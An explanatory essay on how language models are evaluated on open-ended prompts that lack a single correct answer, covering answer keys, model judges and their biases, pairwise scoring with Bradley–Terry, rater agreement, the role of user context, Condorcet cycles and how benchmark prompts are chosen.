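# Evaluating language models on open-ended tasks that have no single correct answer

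## What a benchmark is made of, and what ground truth means

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. A benchmark is a standard test that gives every model the same inputs and scores the replies by a fixed procedure. Most early benchmarks used questions with one right answer, such as arithmetic problems and multiple-choice exams, because a computer can check those answers in bulk. But much of what people ask of language models has no single right answer. Someone who wants advice about a difficult colleague, or an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old, could be well served by many very different replies. Evaluating models on open-ended tasks means measuring how well they handle such requests.

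A benchmark has three parts: a fixed set of inputs, called prompts; a scoring rule that turns each response into a number or a verdict; and whatever the rule uses to score the response, which may be an answer key, a stored response, a list of criteria (a rubric) or a judge (another language model that does the grading). In GSM8K, a widely used test of grade-school mathematics, the prompts are word problems, the rule is exact match and the key holds the final answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds that the prompts and the rule together stand for some ability the benchmark is meant to measure, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which they do measure that ability, and a benchmark can lack it even if every score is computed correctly.

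### Where exact match works and where it fails

For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the key is "Paris", the rule compares the response with the key as strings of characters, and the response earns one point or none. The response "The capital is Paris" is correct but would fail this comparison because it is a different string from "Paris". Designers avoid this problem by asking for the answer alone or by extracting it from the response before comparing. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that once designers have settled these details, any two evaluators will calculate the same accuracy from the same outputs.

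Suppose the answer key for the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" contains only "Time is a river." If scoring requires an exact match, "Time is a thief" scores zero, and so does a recipe for soup. Counting shared words instead does not help much. "Time is a thief" now gets credit for three words out of four, but only because it repeats the least interesting part of the sentence, while "Each year tears a page out of me" shares only "a" with the key. Both methods work poorly because the acceptable set for this prompt, meaning all the responses that would count as good answers, is enormous, and the key contains only one of them.

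Benchmark makers have mostly used questions of the first kind. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method.

| Scoring method | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match (one correct answer, with partial credit) | 20.9% | 0.9% |
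| Language-model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because many benchmarks combine methods. The sample stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the share that uses judges may well be higher today. The same review found that 46.4% of the benchmarks included some free-response prompts. That is far more than the share using judges or human raters, so many benchmarks evidently let a model write freely and check only the part of its reply that has a fixed answer.

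### Four things that people call "the right answer"

Ground truth is the fact or label that settles whether a response is right, regardless of who is grading. By the early 1970s, people in remote sensing were using the phrase for data about the earth's surface used to calibrate measurements made from a distance. Paris is the capital of France whether or not the grader knows it, and a sorting program either sorts the list or doesn't. A prompt that asks for a metaphor about time has no such fact. Prompts can lack ground truth for different reasons, and taste is only one of them.

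A reference answer is a stored response, written by a person or a model, that the scoring rule compares with other responses. If the question asks for the capital of France, the reference answer states the ground truth, which is probably why people so often use the two terms interchangeably. But if the task is to write a metaphor for time, "Time is a river" can be a reference answer without being the ground truth. A different response may be worse, just as good or better, and we cannot tell which from the difference alone.

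A gold label is the single verdict that a benchmark treats as correct for an item, usually the majority vote of several raters (people who grade or compare responses). If five raters compare two metaphors and three prefer the first, the gold label is "first", just as it would be if all five had preferred it. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) objects that this discards the information in the disagreement, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the two responses were nearly equal or some raters had a systematic bias. A gold label can also be false when the item has a factual answer. Raschka notes that human reviewers overlook errors in specialist subjects and sometimes prefer a familiar style of writing.

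A baseline model's output is a stored response that evaluators compare with each tested model's response. It need not be right, or even good, as long as the same one is used for every tested model.

One benchmark can contain several of these at once. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the website of that name, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The paper also describes an automatic test with 350 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, read three models' answers and write a reference answer. They took the baseline answers from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo then judged the tested model's answer against the baseline answer, with the prompt and the reference answer also provided. Neither the reference nor the baseline was ground truth. The reference was an aid to grading and the baseline was the answer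 to beat, so a model could win without its answer resembling the reference.

### Judges, single grading and pairwise comparison

More people began using language models as judges after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, many of them open-ended.

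A judge can work in two main ways. In single grading, it sees one response and assigns a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to Zheng and colleagues, single grading may miss small differences between two good responses, and its scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is steadier, they say, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs).

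Scores and rankings can leave different impressions of the same responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model score and rank all the answers. The weakest model collected about 66% of the available points, although its average rank was 6.99 out of eight. A reader who saw only the points might think it gives passable medical advice. Rankings can mislead in the opposite direction, since some model must come last even if all eight are excellent.

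Judges often favour longer answers, though how strongly depends on the judge and the test. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, but some of that gain may be deserved because a longer medical answer may also be more complete. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by pairing answers with expanded versions, about 2.8 times as long, that deserved no better than a tie. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The difference was +0.44 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and −0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter version slightly more often.

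Judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, usually the first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far each of 21 judges departed from choosing the first position half the time, and found departures from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. A small departure doesn't show that a judge is consistent, because a judge that favours the first position in some comparisons and the second in others can show no net preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising inside model responses, instead measured how often verdicts were inconsistent after the two responses were swapped, and found an average of 31.4% across eight judges. The usual precaution, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, is to run every comparison in both orders and record a win only if the same response wins both times, and a tie otherwise.

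### From verdicts to scores

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate against a baseline model:

win rate = 100% × (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

If a tie counts as half a win, a model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses on 100 prompts has a win rate of 60%. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts, the judge instead gives a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists two properties that make a win rate easy to interpret: a baseline compared with itself scores 50%, and if the two models trade places, the new win rate is 100% minus the old one. The win rate is still relative to the baseline. A model can score 60% against a poor baseline and still write poor responses, and a different baseline can change the order of the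 models.

Win rates become awkward when models have faced different opponents. On Chatbot Arena, visitors' votes produce an uneven patchwork of match-ups, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains why a plain average of wins would mislead there: it ignores how strong the opponents were. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical model that turns the results of pairwise comparisons into one strength score per competitor. It goes back to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and chess and Go federations use it too. If s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of two competitors, both positive numbers, then

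P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, also give the form that statisticians usually prefer, in which u is the natural logarithm of s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to every competitor's u doesn't change any prediction. Logistic regression estimates the scores by finding the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

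The model can predict results between competitors that have never met. If A beats M 60% of the time and M beats B 60% of the time, then A's strength is 60/40 = 1.5 times M's, and M's is 1.5 times B's, so A's is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times B's. The predicted chance that A beats B is 2.25 / (2.25 + 1), or about 69%. Leaderboards often convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, and the gap between A and B is about 141 points.

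That prediction assumes that preferences don't form cycles, which can be false. A, M and B might behave like rock, paper and scissors, with B beating A, and no set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle. Fang and colleagues describe this limitation in terms of free parameters. Among 20 models there are 190 separate true win probabilities, which the Bradley–Terry model has to fit with 19 parameters. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for such inconsistencies on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, between 4% and 8.5% of prompts produced inconsistent preferences among three models, depending on the trio. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21% to 23% did. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, no cycle remained among the 20 models they compared, so the assumption looks acceptable for ranking models overall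 with a strong judge, but much less reliable for any single prompt.

### Measuring agreement

Research on these methods often uses Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Xu and colleagues report a tau of 0.821 between AlpacaEval's ranking of their 20 models and Chatbot Arena's, which works out to 173 pairs in the same order and 17 reversed.

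Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders choosing at random between two responses would agree on about half the items, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues found a much larger drop on MT-Bench, where judges that matched the human verdict about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the drop to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, since the 85% figure leaves out every pair that the human raters called a tie, and the kappa seems to include them.

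Neither statistic shows whether the labels are trustworthy. MT-Bench's labels record which response human experts preferred, while those in JudgeBench, a set of 350 items for testing judges, record which response is objectively correct. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench.

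## Why an open-ended prompt may have no single expected answer

Whether a response is good depends on who is asking and why. The context c of a prompt x consists of the facts about the user and their purpose that affect how good a response is. The acceptable set A(x, c) contains every good response to x in context c. "Explain inflation" has a different acceptable set for a ten-year-old than for an economics student, and the two sets may have no response in common.

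Two responses are equivalent for a purpose if it makes no difference which of them the user gets. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are equivalent for anyone who wants to know the capital of France. A prompt x has an expected answer in a context c only if the set of acceptable responses, A(x, c), contains at least one response and all the responses in it are equivalent. Any one of them can then serve as the reference answer.

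Whether two responses count as different can depend on the purpose of the comparison. If two models are asked how many divisors 196 has, one might factorise it as 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1), while the other lists all nine. A mathematics benchmark should treat the two responses as equivalent, but a teacher deciding which one to show a class should not. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) use this prompt in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, which sorts tasks into eight categories by what would make two responses meaningfully different to a user. In creative writing, that might be the plot or the genre, and in advice, it might be the view that the response takes. For a question with one verifiable answer, differences between correct responses don't count.

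In a small study, 22 people marked 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half saw a general definition of a meaningful difference and half saw one written for the type of task, yet the majority verdicts of the two groups were closely correlated (0.90). Individual labels matched 99% of the time for questions with one correct answer and 74% of the time for creative writing. These results suggest that people largely share a sense of equivalence but find it harder to apply to stories than to facts.

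### Five cases that are easy to confuse

| Case | Example prompt | What the acceptable responses have in common |
|---|---|---|
| One content in many wordings | What is the capital of France? | They all name Paris |
| Several different good contents | Write a metaphor about time. | Very little |
| Missing context | Who is the richest club in the championship? | It depends which championship, which year and what "richest" means |
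| Disagreement about values | Is it wrong to eat meat? | People disagree about which responses are acceptable |
| An answer that nobody knows yet | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? (asked in 2025) | They all say yes, though nobody could have confirmed it |

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) discuss the football question in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* It comes from a real benchmark whose answer key contains only "Manchester City". GPT-4o answered "Leicester City" and got no credit, although its answer is sensible if "championship" means the second division of English football, where Leicester has played in recent years. Each reading may well have one right answer, so a benchmark can keep a separate answer key for each, as *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) does for underspecified questions about finance.

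Extra facts help less when people disagree about values. Two people can know the same things about farming, nutrition and animal minds and still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Adding "according to a utilitarian" to the prompt might produce an answer they both accept, but only because it changes the question.

A question can have a correct answer before anyone knows it. A benchmark maker who asked models in 2025 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true would have had no answer key, but "yes" would have been right. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein,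 2026) reports a complete check with no errors. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, adds that the theorem he proved is exactly the hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time because it lacks knowledge, because the prompt has several right answers, or because the prompt leaves out necessary context. To separate these cases, *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one missing a detail needed to answer. The researchers tested 16 methods of estimating how far to trust a model's answer, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the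 model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on the questions with a single right answer but 0.26 on those with several. All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers, and all did worse when the researchers mixed in questions with missing context. A model that lacks knowledge should look up the answer or decline, whereas a model that lacks context should ask the user for it.

### The argument by premises

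The argument that some prompts have no expected answer has three premises:

1. An expected answer can serve as a scoring key only if every acceptable response is equivalent to it.
2. For many prompts, some acceptable responses are not equivalent to one another.
3. No principled rule selects one of those responses as the expected answer.

If all three are true, the expected answer to such a prompt is undefined, not just unknown. Research can't find the expected metaphor about time, for example, because there isn't one, whereas a proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unresolved in 2025, would supply the correct answer to that question.

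Scoring against a single answer key gives credit only to responses equivalent to the key, so if a prompt has two acceptable responses that are not equivalent to each other, at least one will be marked wrong. Storing every acceptable answer solves this for "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has about twenty, but not for a prompt that asks for a metaphor, because nobody could list all the acceptable ones.

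Another fix is to test each response directly instead of comparing it with an answer key. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" has no single expected answer, since Alpöge's first proof ran to about 17 million lines and a shortened version followed five days later. A proof checker accepts either one without needing a reference proof. A prompt can therefore lack an expected answer and still have ground truth. Advice and metaphors mostly lack both, because no checker can determine whether a piece of advice is good.

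### Are open-ended prompts only incomplete?

One objection is that whenever an open-ended prompt seems to have several different good answers, it is missing context that would determine a single one. "Is coffee good for you?" has no single answer for everyone, but it might have one for a 60-year-old with high blood pressure who drinks five cups a day.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of how much context matters, sampled 3,580 queries from five model-evaluation datasets, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. GPT-4o labelled each query, with more than one label allowed. It labelled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous, while 27% were labelled "closed-ended", meaning that they call for a specific, concise answer. The 76% overestimates the share of prompts with no expected answer, because the label covers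 any query that allows multiple detailed responses. For example, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" allows many explanations, but they should all contain much the same biology.

Three models then labeled each query by whether it needed more context, and all three labeled 1,881 queries, or 53%, as needing it. For each of those queries, the models generated about nine follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" for the query about coffee. The 251 people who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

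The researchers compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the standard setting, neither the models nor the evaluators saw any context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it. In the third, both the models and the evaluators saw it. Five judges evaluated the responses, and three people rated each of 100 examples for every pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 human ratings.

Context raised agreement among evaluators by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. The gains were larger for the judges than for the human raters. All six of the judges' gains were statistically significant, compared with one of six for the human raters.

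Context also reversed some rankings. The table gives the percentage of examples that each model in a pair won, and the remainder are ties.

| Pair | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| | Judges | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
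| | Judges | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| | Judges | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

The human raters preferred the same model in all three pairs when only they received the context. Their preference reversed in two pairs once the models received it too, probably because the models differ in how well they use information about the user, which the standard setting doesn't test. The judges' preferred model changed in all three pairs when only they received the context, although one of those pairs had been nearly tied without it.

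Evaluators who had context were about 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify their choice by style, length or tone. In a separate analysis, a judge rated GPT-4o's default responses as a better fit for Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. This finding is tentative because human ratings of the same responses correlated only weakly to moderately with the judge's (0.28 to 0.65).

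#### What disagreement remains

Missing context does not seem to fully explain why raters disagree, since human agreement was only between 74% and 76% with context for both sides. Agreement here is the share of ratings that match the majority verdict, so even a two-to-one split counts as 67%.

The published match counts and win rates together imply how often all three raters agreed. A unanimous example contributes three matches out of three ratings, a two-to-one split contributes two, and an example on which all three differ contributes one. The win rates leave out examples without a majority. These figures imply that the raters comparing GPT-4o and Gemini were unanimous on 30 of 100 examples without context and 37 with it. The number rose from 18 to 34 for Claude and Llama, and from 29 to 36 for Gemma and Jamba. Three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would be unanimous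 on 25 on average.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to carelessness, and about nine follow-up questions can't cover everything that matters to a person. Ties are better evidence than disagreement that different responses can be equally acceptable. When both models had the context, the share of examples that people called a tie rose from 11% to 14%, from 4% to 20% and from 7% to 16% in the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to have a clear preference when both responses take the context into account. By contrast, the judges declared ties on fewer than 0.3% of examples, which the researchers attribute to the judges checking each piece of context explicitly and magnifying small differences.

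Later studies support part of the objection. Huang and colleagues used a model to look for underspecified questions in four factual benchmarks, and it flagged 16% to 53% of the questions in each. They then had models add the missing details to the flagged questions without changing the gold answers. Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, by 8 to 20 points. The rewriting models could see the gold answers, so the researchers treat the gains as an upper bound. The results are still good evidence that many apparent errors on factual benchmarks come from missing context.

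Context matters for advice too. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a judge rate the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale. Without any information about the user, the judge gave an average rating of about 5, or "safe". When the judge was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of low income combined with illness and isolation, the average for the same answers fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The same response can therefore belong to A(x, c) for one user and not for another. Including as many as five facts about the user in the prompt didn't fully close the gap. The study did not validate the judge's ratings against those of experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

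Missing context does not always have much effect. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that search for sources and write research reports. Removing limits on the scope of a request or obscuring its technical terms lowered scores substantially, while removing the user's preferences usually had a smaller effect that was often not significant. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), an explanation of the user's request consistently helped judges on one dataset but made no significant difference on another.

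None of these studies shows that providing context eliminates disagreement, and two others found that disagreement persisted. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each model response, and all five gave the same rating about 25% of the time. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) concerns a labelling task rather than open-ended responses, but it addresses whether raters disagree only because their instructions are unclear. The researchers used about 50 pilot examples to find and fix gaps in the guidelines before the main labelling began. Raters still disagreed on a set of borderline examples, although all five gave different labels only about 1% of the time.

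Adding context to a prompt may still leave many acceptable answers, though an objector could always ask for more. If the user who wants a metaphor about time is a poet, dislikes rivers, is writing about her grandmother and needs exactly eight words, many metaphors still qualify. At some point the only way to leave a single one is to add that she wants that metaphor, which puts the answer in the context. There is also no reason to think she had such a preference before she saw some candidates. The objection that enough context would determine the answer succeeds for the football club and for much of medicine and finance, but I see no way to extend it to every open-ended prompt.

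### Is the best answer the expected one?

If a prompt asks for a metaphor about time, even the best metaphor would be a poor choice of expected answer, because a response's resemblance to it doesn't measure the response's quality. The same is true of "Time is a river." A grader would still need some way to judge quality, and could then apply it to each response directly.

If an open-ended prompt had a unique best answer, the premise that no principled rule selects one response would be false. The number of possible responses below a given length is finite, so if every pair could be ranked consistently, at least one response would have nothing ranked above it. Whether a unique best answer exists therefore depends on whose ranking is used, whether it covers every pair, and whether responses tie for first place.

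#### Three raters and three responses

Suppose the prompt is "A colleague keeps taking credit for my work. What should I do?" and there are three responses. One recommends talking to the colleague, one recommends telling the manager, and one recommends keeping records for a few months before doing anything. Three raters rank them as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Talk | Manager | Records |
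| Ben | Manager | Records | Talk |
| Cleo | Records | Talk | Manager |

Ana and Cleo prefer "talk" to "manager", Ana and Ben prefer "manager" to "records", and Ben and Cleo prefer "records" to "talk". Each response therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each rater's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

The order of voting can hide the problem. If the raters first choose between "talk" and "manager", "talk" wins but then loses to "records". If they start with "manager" and "records", the overall winner is "talk", and if they start with "records" and "talk", it is "manager". In each case, the response left out of the first vote wins. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second produces a tie, with three points for each response. Scores out of ten would usually produce a winner, but using them assumes that Ana's 8 means the same as Ben's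 8.

No single quality score can represent the majority's preferences here, because "talk" would need a higher score than "manager", "manager" a higher score than "records", and "records" a higher score than "talk". Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair of responses is tied, a score that matches every majority preference exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, meaning a loop like this one.

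There are six ways to rank three responses, so three raters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, of which 12 produce a cycle. If all combinations were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6%. Liu and colleagues get about 6% for a large population when they vary the share of people who hold each ranking. They also prove that when three or more raters rank responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. Cycles among weaker responses don't matter if another response beats them all, but the chance that such a winner exists falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three raters and n responses.

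These proofs allow some responses to be more popular than others, within limits, but they treat each rater's ranking as an independent random draw. Real raters mostly agree that a rambling or mistaken response is worse than a clear and accurate one, which makes cycles less likely. Condorcet cycles are rare in large real elections. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports no cycles among four models compared under 45 scoring policies, and one model beat each of the others by a majority. Cycles therefore show that a majority vote cannot guarantee a best answer, but not that open-ended prompts usually lack one.

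A cycle doesn't require several people, either. A single rater who compares responses on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever response wins on two of the three, can end up in the same loop. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a search for such cycles among models tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with measures such as accuracy, running time and output length acting as voters. It found at least one in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects. The search covered every combination of three measures, so it had many chances to find one, and the result is about models and not individual responses. (Judges can also have cyclic preferences, as Xu and colleagues found on AlpacaEval's prompts.)

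A better voting rule would not solve the problem in general. Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No such rule can simultaneously respect every unanimous preference, rank each pair of options using only how people rank that pair, and prevent one person from deciding every outcome. A benchmark maker can give up one of these conditions, but people can reasonably disagree about which one, and the choice may determine which response ranks first.

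#### Ties and responses that are hard to compare

Even one person may be unable to name a best answer, and the simplest reason is that two answers can be equally good. If a cookbook and a concert ticket would be equally good presents for someone's mother, a friend can recommend either without doing any harm. But a benchmark that stores one of them as the key will mark the other wrong.

There may also be pairs of responses that aren't equally good even though neither is better. A bride's brother might compare two toasts for her wedding, one funny and one moving, and think neither is better than the other. If they were equal, fixing a weak joke in the funny toast should make it better than the moving one. But he may agree that the joke has improved and still not prefer the funny toast. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable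 Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025) illustrates it with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still wouldn't be clearly better than the musical one.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument establishes, and their disagreement bears directly on whether the best answer exists:

- Some think that one option is in fact better, or that the two are equal, and that people simply don't know enough to tell. In that case a best toast may exist, and it is unknown in the way that the truth of the Riemann hypothesis was unknown in 2025.
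- John Broome and others think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that it can be indeterminate which toast is better. There would then be no definite fact for a key to record.
- Ruth Chang thinks the two can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. If no other toast beats these two, neither of them is the best.

Isaiah Berlin made the stronger claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his view to AI and concludes that no correct weights for such values exist. If Berlin is right, the premise that no principled rule selects one response is true almost by definition for a question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. His view is controversial, but the argument about expected answers doesn't depend on it, because vagueness, parity or an ordinary tie would be enough.

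Preference data can't easily settle which explanation is right. A rater who must choose between two toasts will pick one, and the recorded choice will be the same whether she had a strong preference or none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice of forcing a choice and not accepting "incomparable" as an answer. But adding that option might not help much. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that it would work only if people could reliably distinguish incomparable responses from equally good ones, and from cases in which they are just unsure.

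The argument's weakest point is that a unique best answer may exist that nobody can identify, which would make it unknown rather than undefined. Even so, a benchmark could not use that answer as its key, because other acceptable responses would not match it.

### Wrong answers can still be well defined

A prompt with no single expected answer can still have many wrong answers. If a prompt asks for a metaphor about time, a soup recipe is wrong, and we can tell without a list of good metaphors. A good answer to why Isaac Newton is famous could discuss gravity, optics or calculus, but it could not credit him with discovering penicillin. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) makes the related point that a research task can allow many valid reports and still have boundaries, such as facts that every report must include.

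Missing context is also less of an obstacle to ruling out bad responses. A response that falls outside A(x, c) for every plausible context c is wrong whoever is asking. Whether coffee is good for you depends on your health, but a reply that coffee cures high blood pressure is wrong for everyone. People who disagree about eating meat can agree that a response is bad if it invents statistics about farming. Benchmark makers can use such agreement to list what a response must not do.

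Ana, Ben and Cleo disagreed about the best way to deal with the colleague. If a fourth response recommended shouting at him in front of the whole team, all three might well rank it last.

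## Choosing the prompts

A benchmark's overall score is an average over its prompts, so the mix of prompts affects which model scores higher. Suppose a model beats a baseline in 60% of comparisons on technical prompts and 40% on writing prompts. On 500 technical and 250 writing prompts, it wins 300 + 100 = 400 of 750 comparisons, or 53%. On 250 technical and 500 writing prompts, it wins 150 + 200 = 350, or 47%, so it loses to the baseline even though its responses are just as good.

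Scores on open-ended prompts tend to have vague names such as "helpfulness", and the choice of prompts largely determines what a model must be good at to score well. The mix of questions also matters in exams with answer keys, but those exams usually have a stated subject, and the key defines a good answer. A GSM8K score, for example, clearly measures grade-school mathematics.

Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena's prompts, uses the first of these mixes, with 500 difficult queries, such as software and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks models separately on each part. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, came fifth on the difficult queries and 18th on creative writing. Readers of a combined score can easily get the weights wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity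 and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the 750 prompts as evenly split, which would give the model in the example above a score of exactly 50%.

On Chatbot Arena, the mix of prompts changes as visitors change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation of how such a shift can affect a ranking. Four models competed on two types of task, and model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. Most early comparisons used the first type and most later ones the second. When D dropped out halfway, the four models finished in a different order than when all of them stayed, because D's early results still counted as if the mix of tasks had not changed.

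### Logs, experts and models as sources

Benchmark makers can take prompts from logs of real conversations, ask experts to write them, or have a model generate them.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Privacy | Leakage into training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | High for the users of that service | Whatever those users ask, with many repeats | Prompts may contain personal details | Likely if developers can get the logs |
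| Experts | Depends on how well they know what users want | Planned, but small because of the cost | Little risk | Little risk until publication |
| Models | Uncertain | Any topic, but often in a similar style | Little risk unless the model works from private material | Little risk for new prompts, though their author may have an advantage |

Prompts collected from real users can cover a narrow range, as they do on Chatbot Arena. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the site's users lean towards software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Users also repeat their own prompts and each other's. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from about 197,000 conversations cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

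A developer with last month's prompts has therefore already seen part of next month's test. To estimate how much this helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's original 500 prompts were 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. Training on prompts and responses similar to those in the test was enough to raise the win rate, even without the test prompts. Part of the gain may be a real improvement at what Arena visitors want, but it doesn't show that the models improved in general.

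Expert-written prompts avoid most of this, but they are expensive. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, at more than $120,000. Much of that was probably spent checking the answers, which an open-ended benchmark wouldn't need. Still, sets of handwritten open-ended prompts are usually small. MT-Bench has 80 prompts. Creative Writing v3, which includes humour and romance, has 32, so each one determines about 3% of the score.

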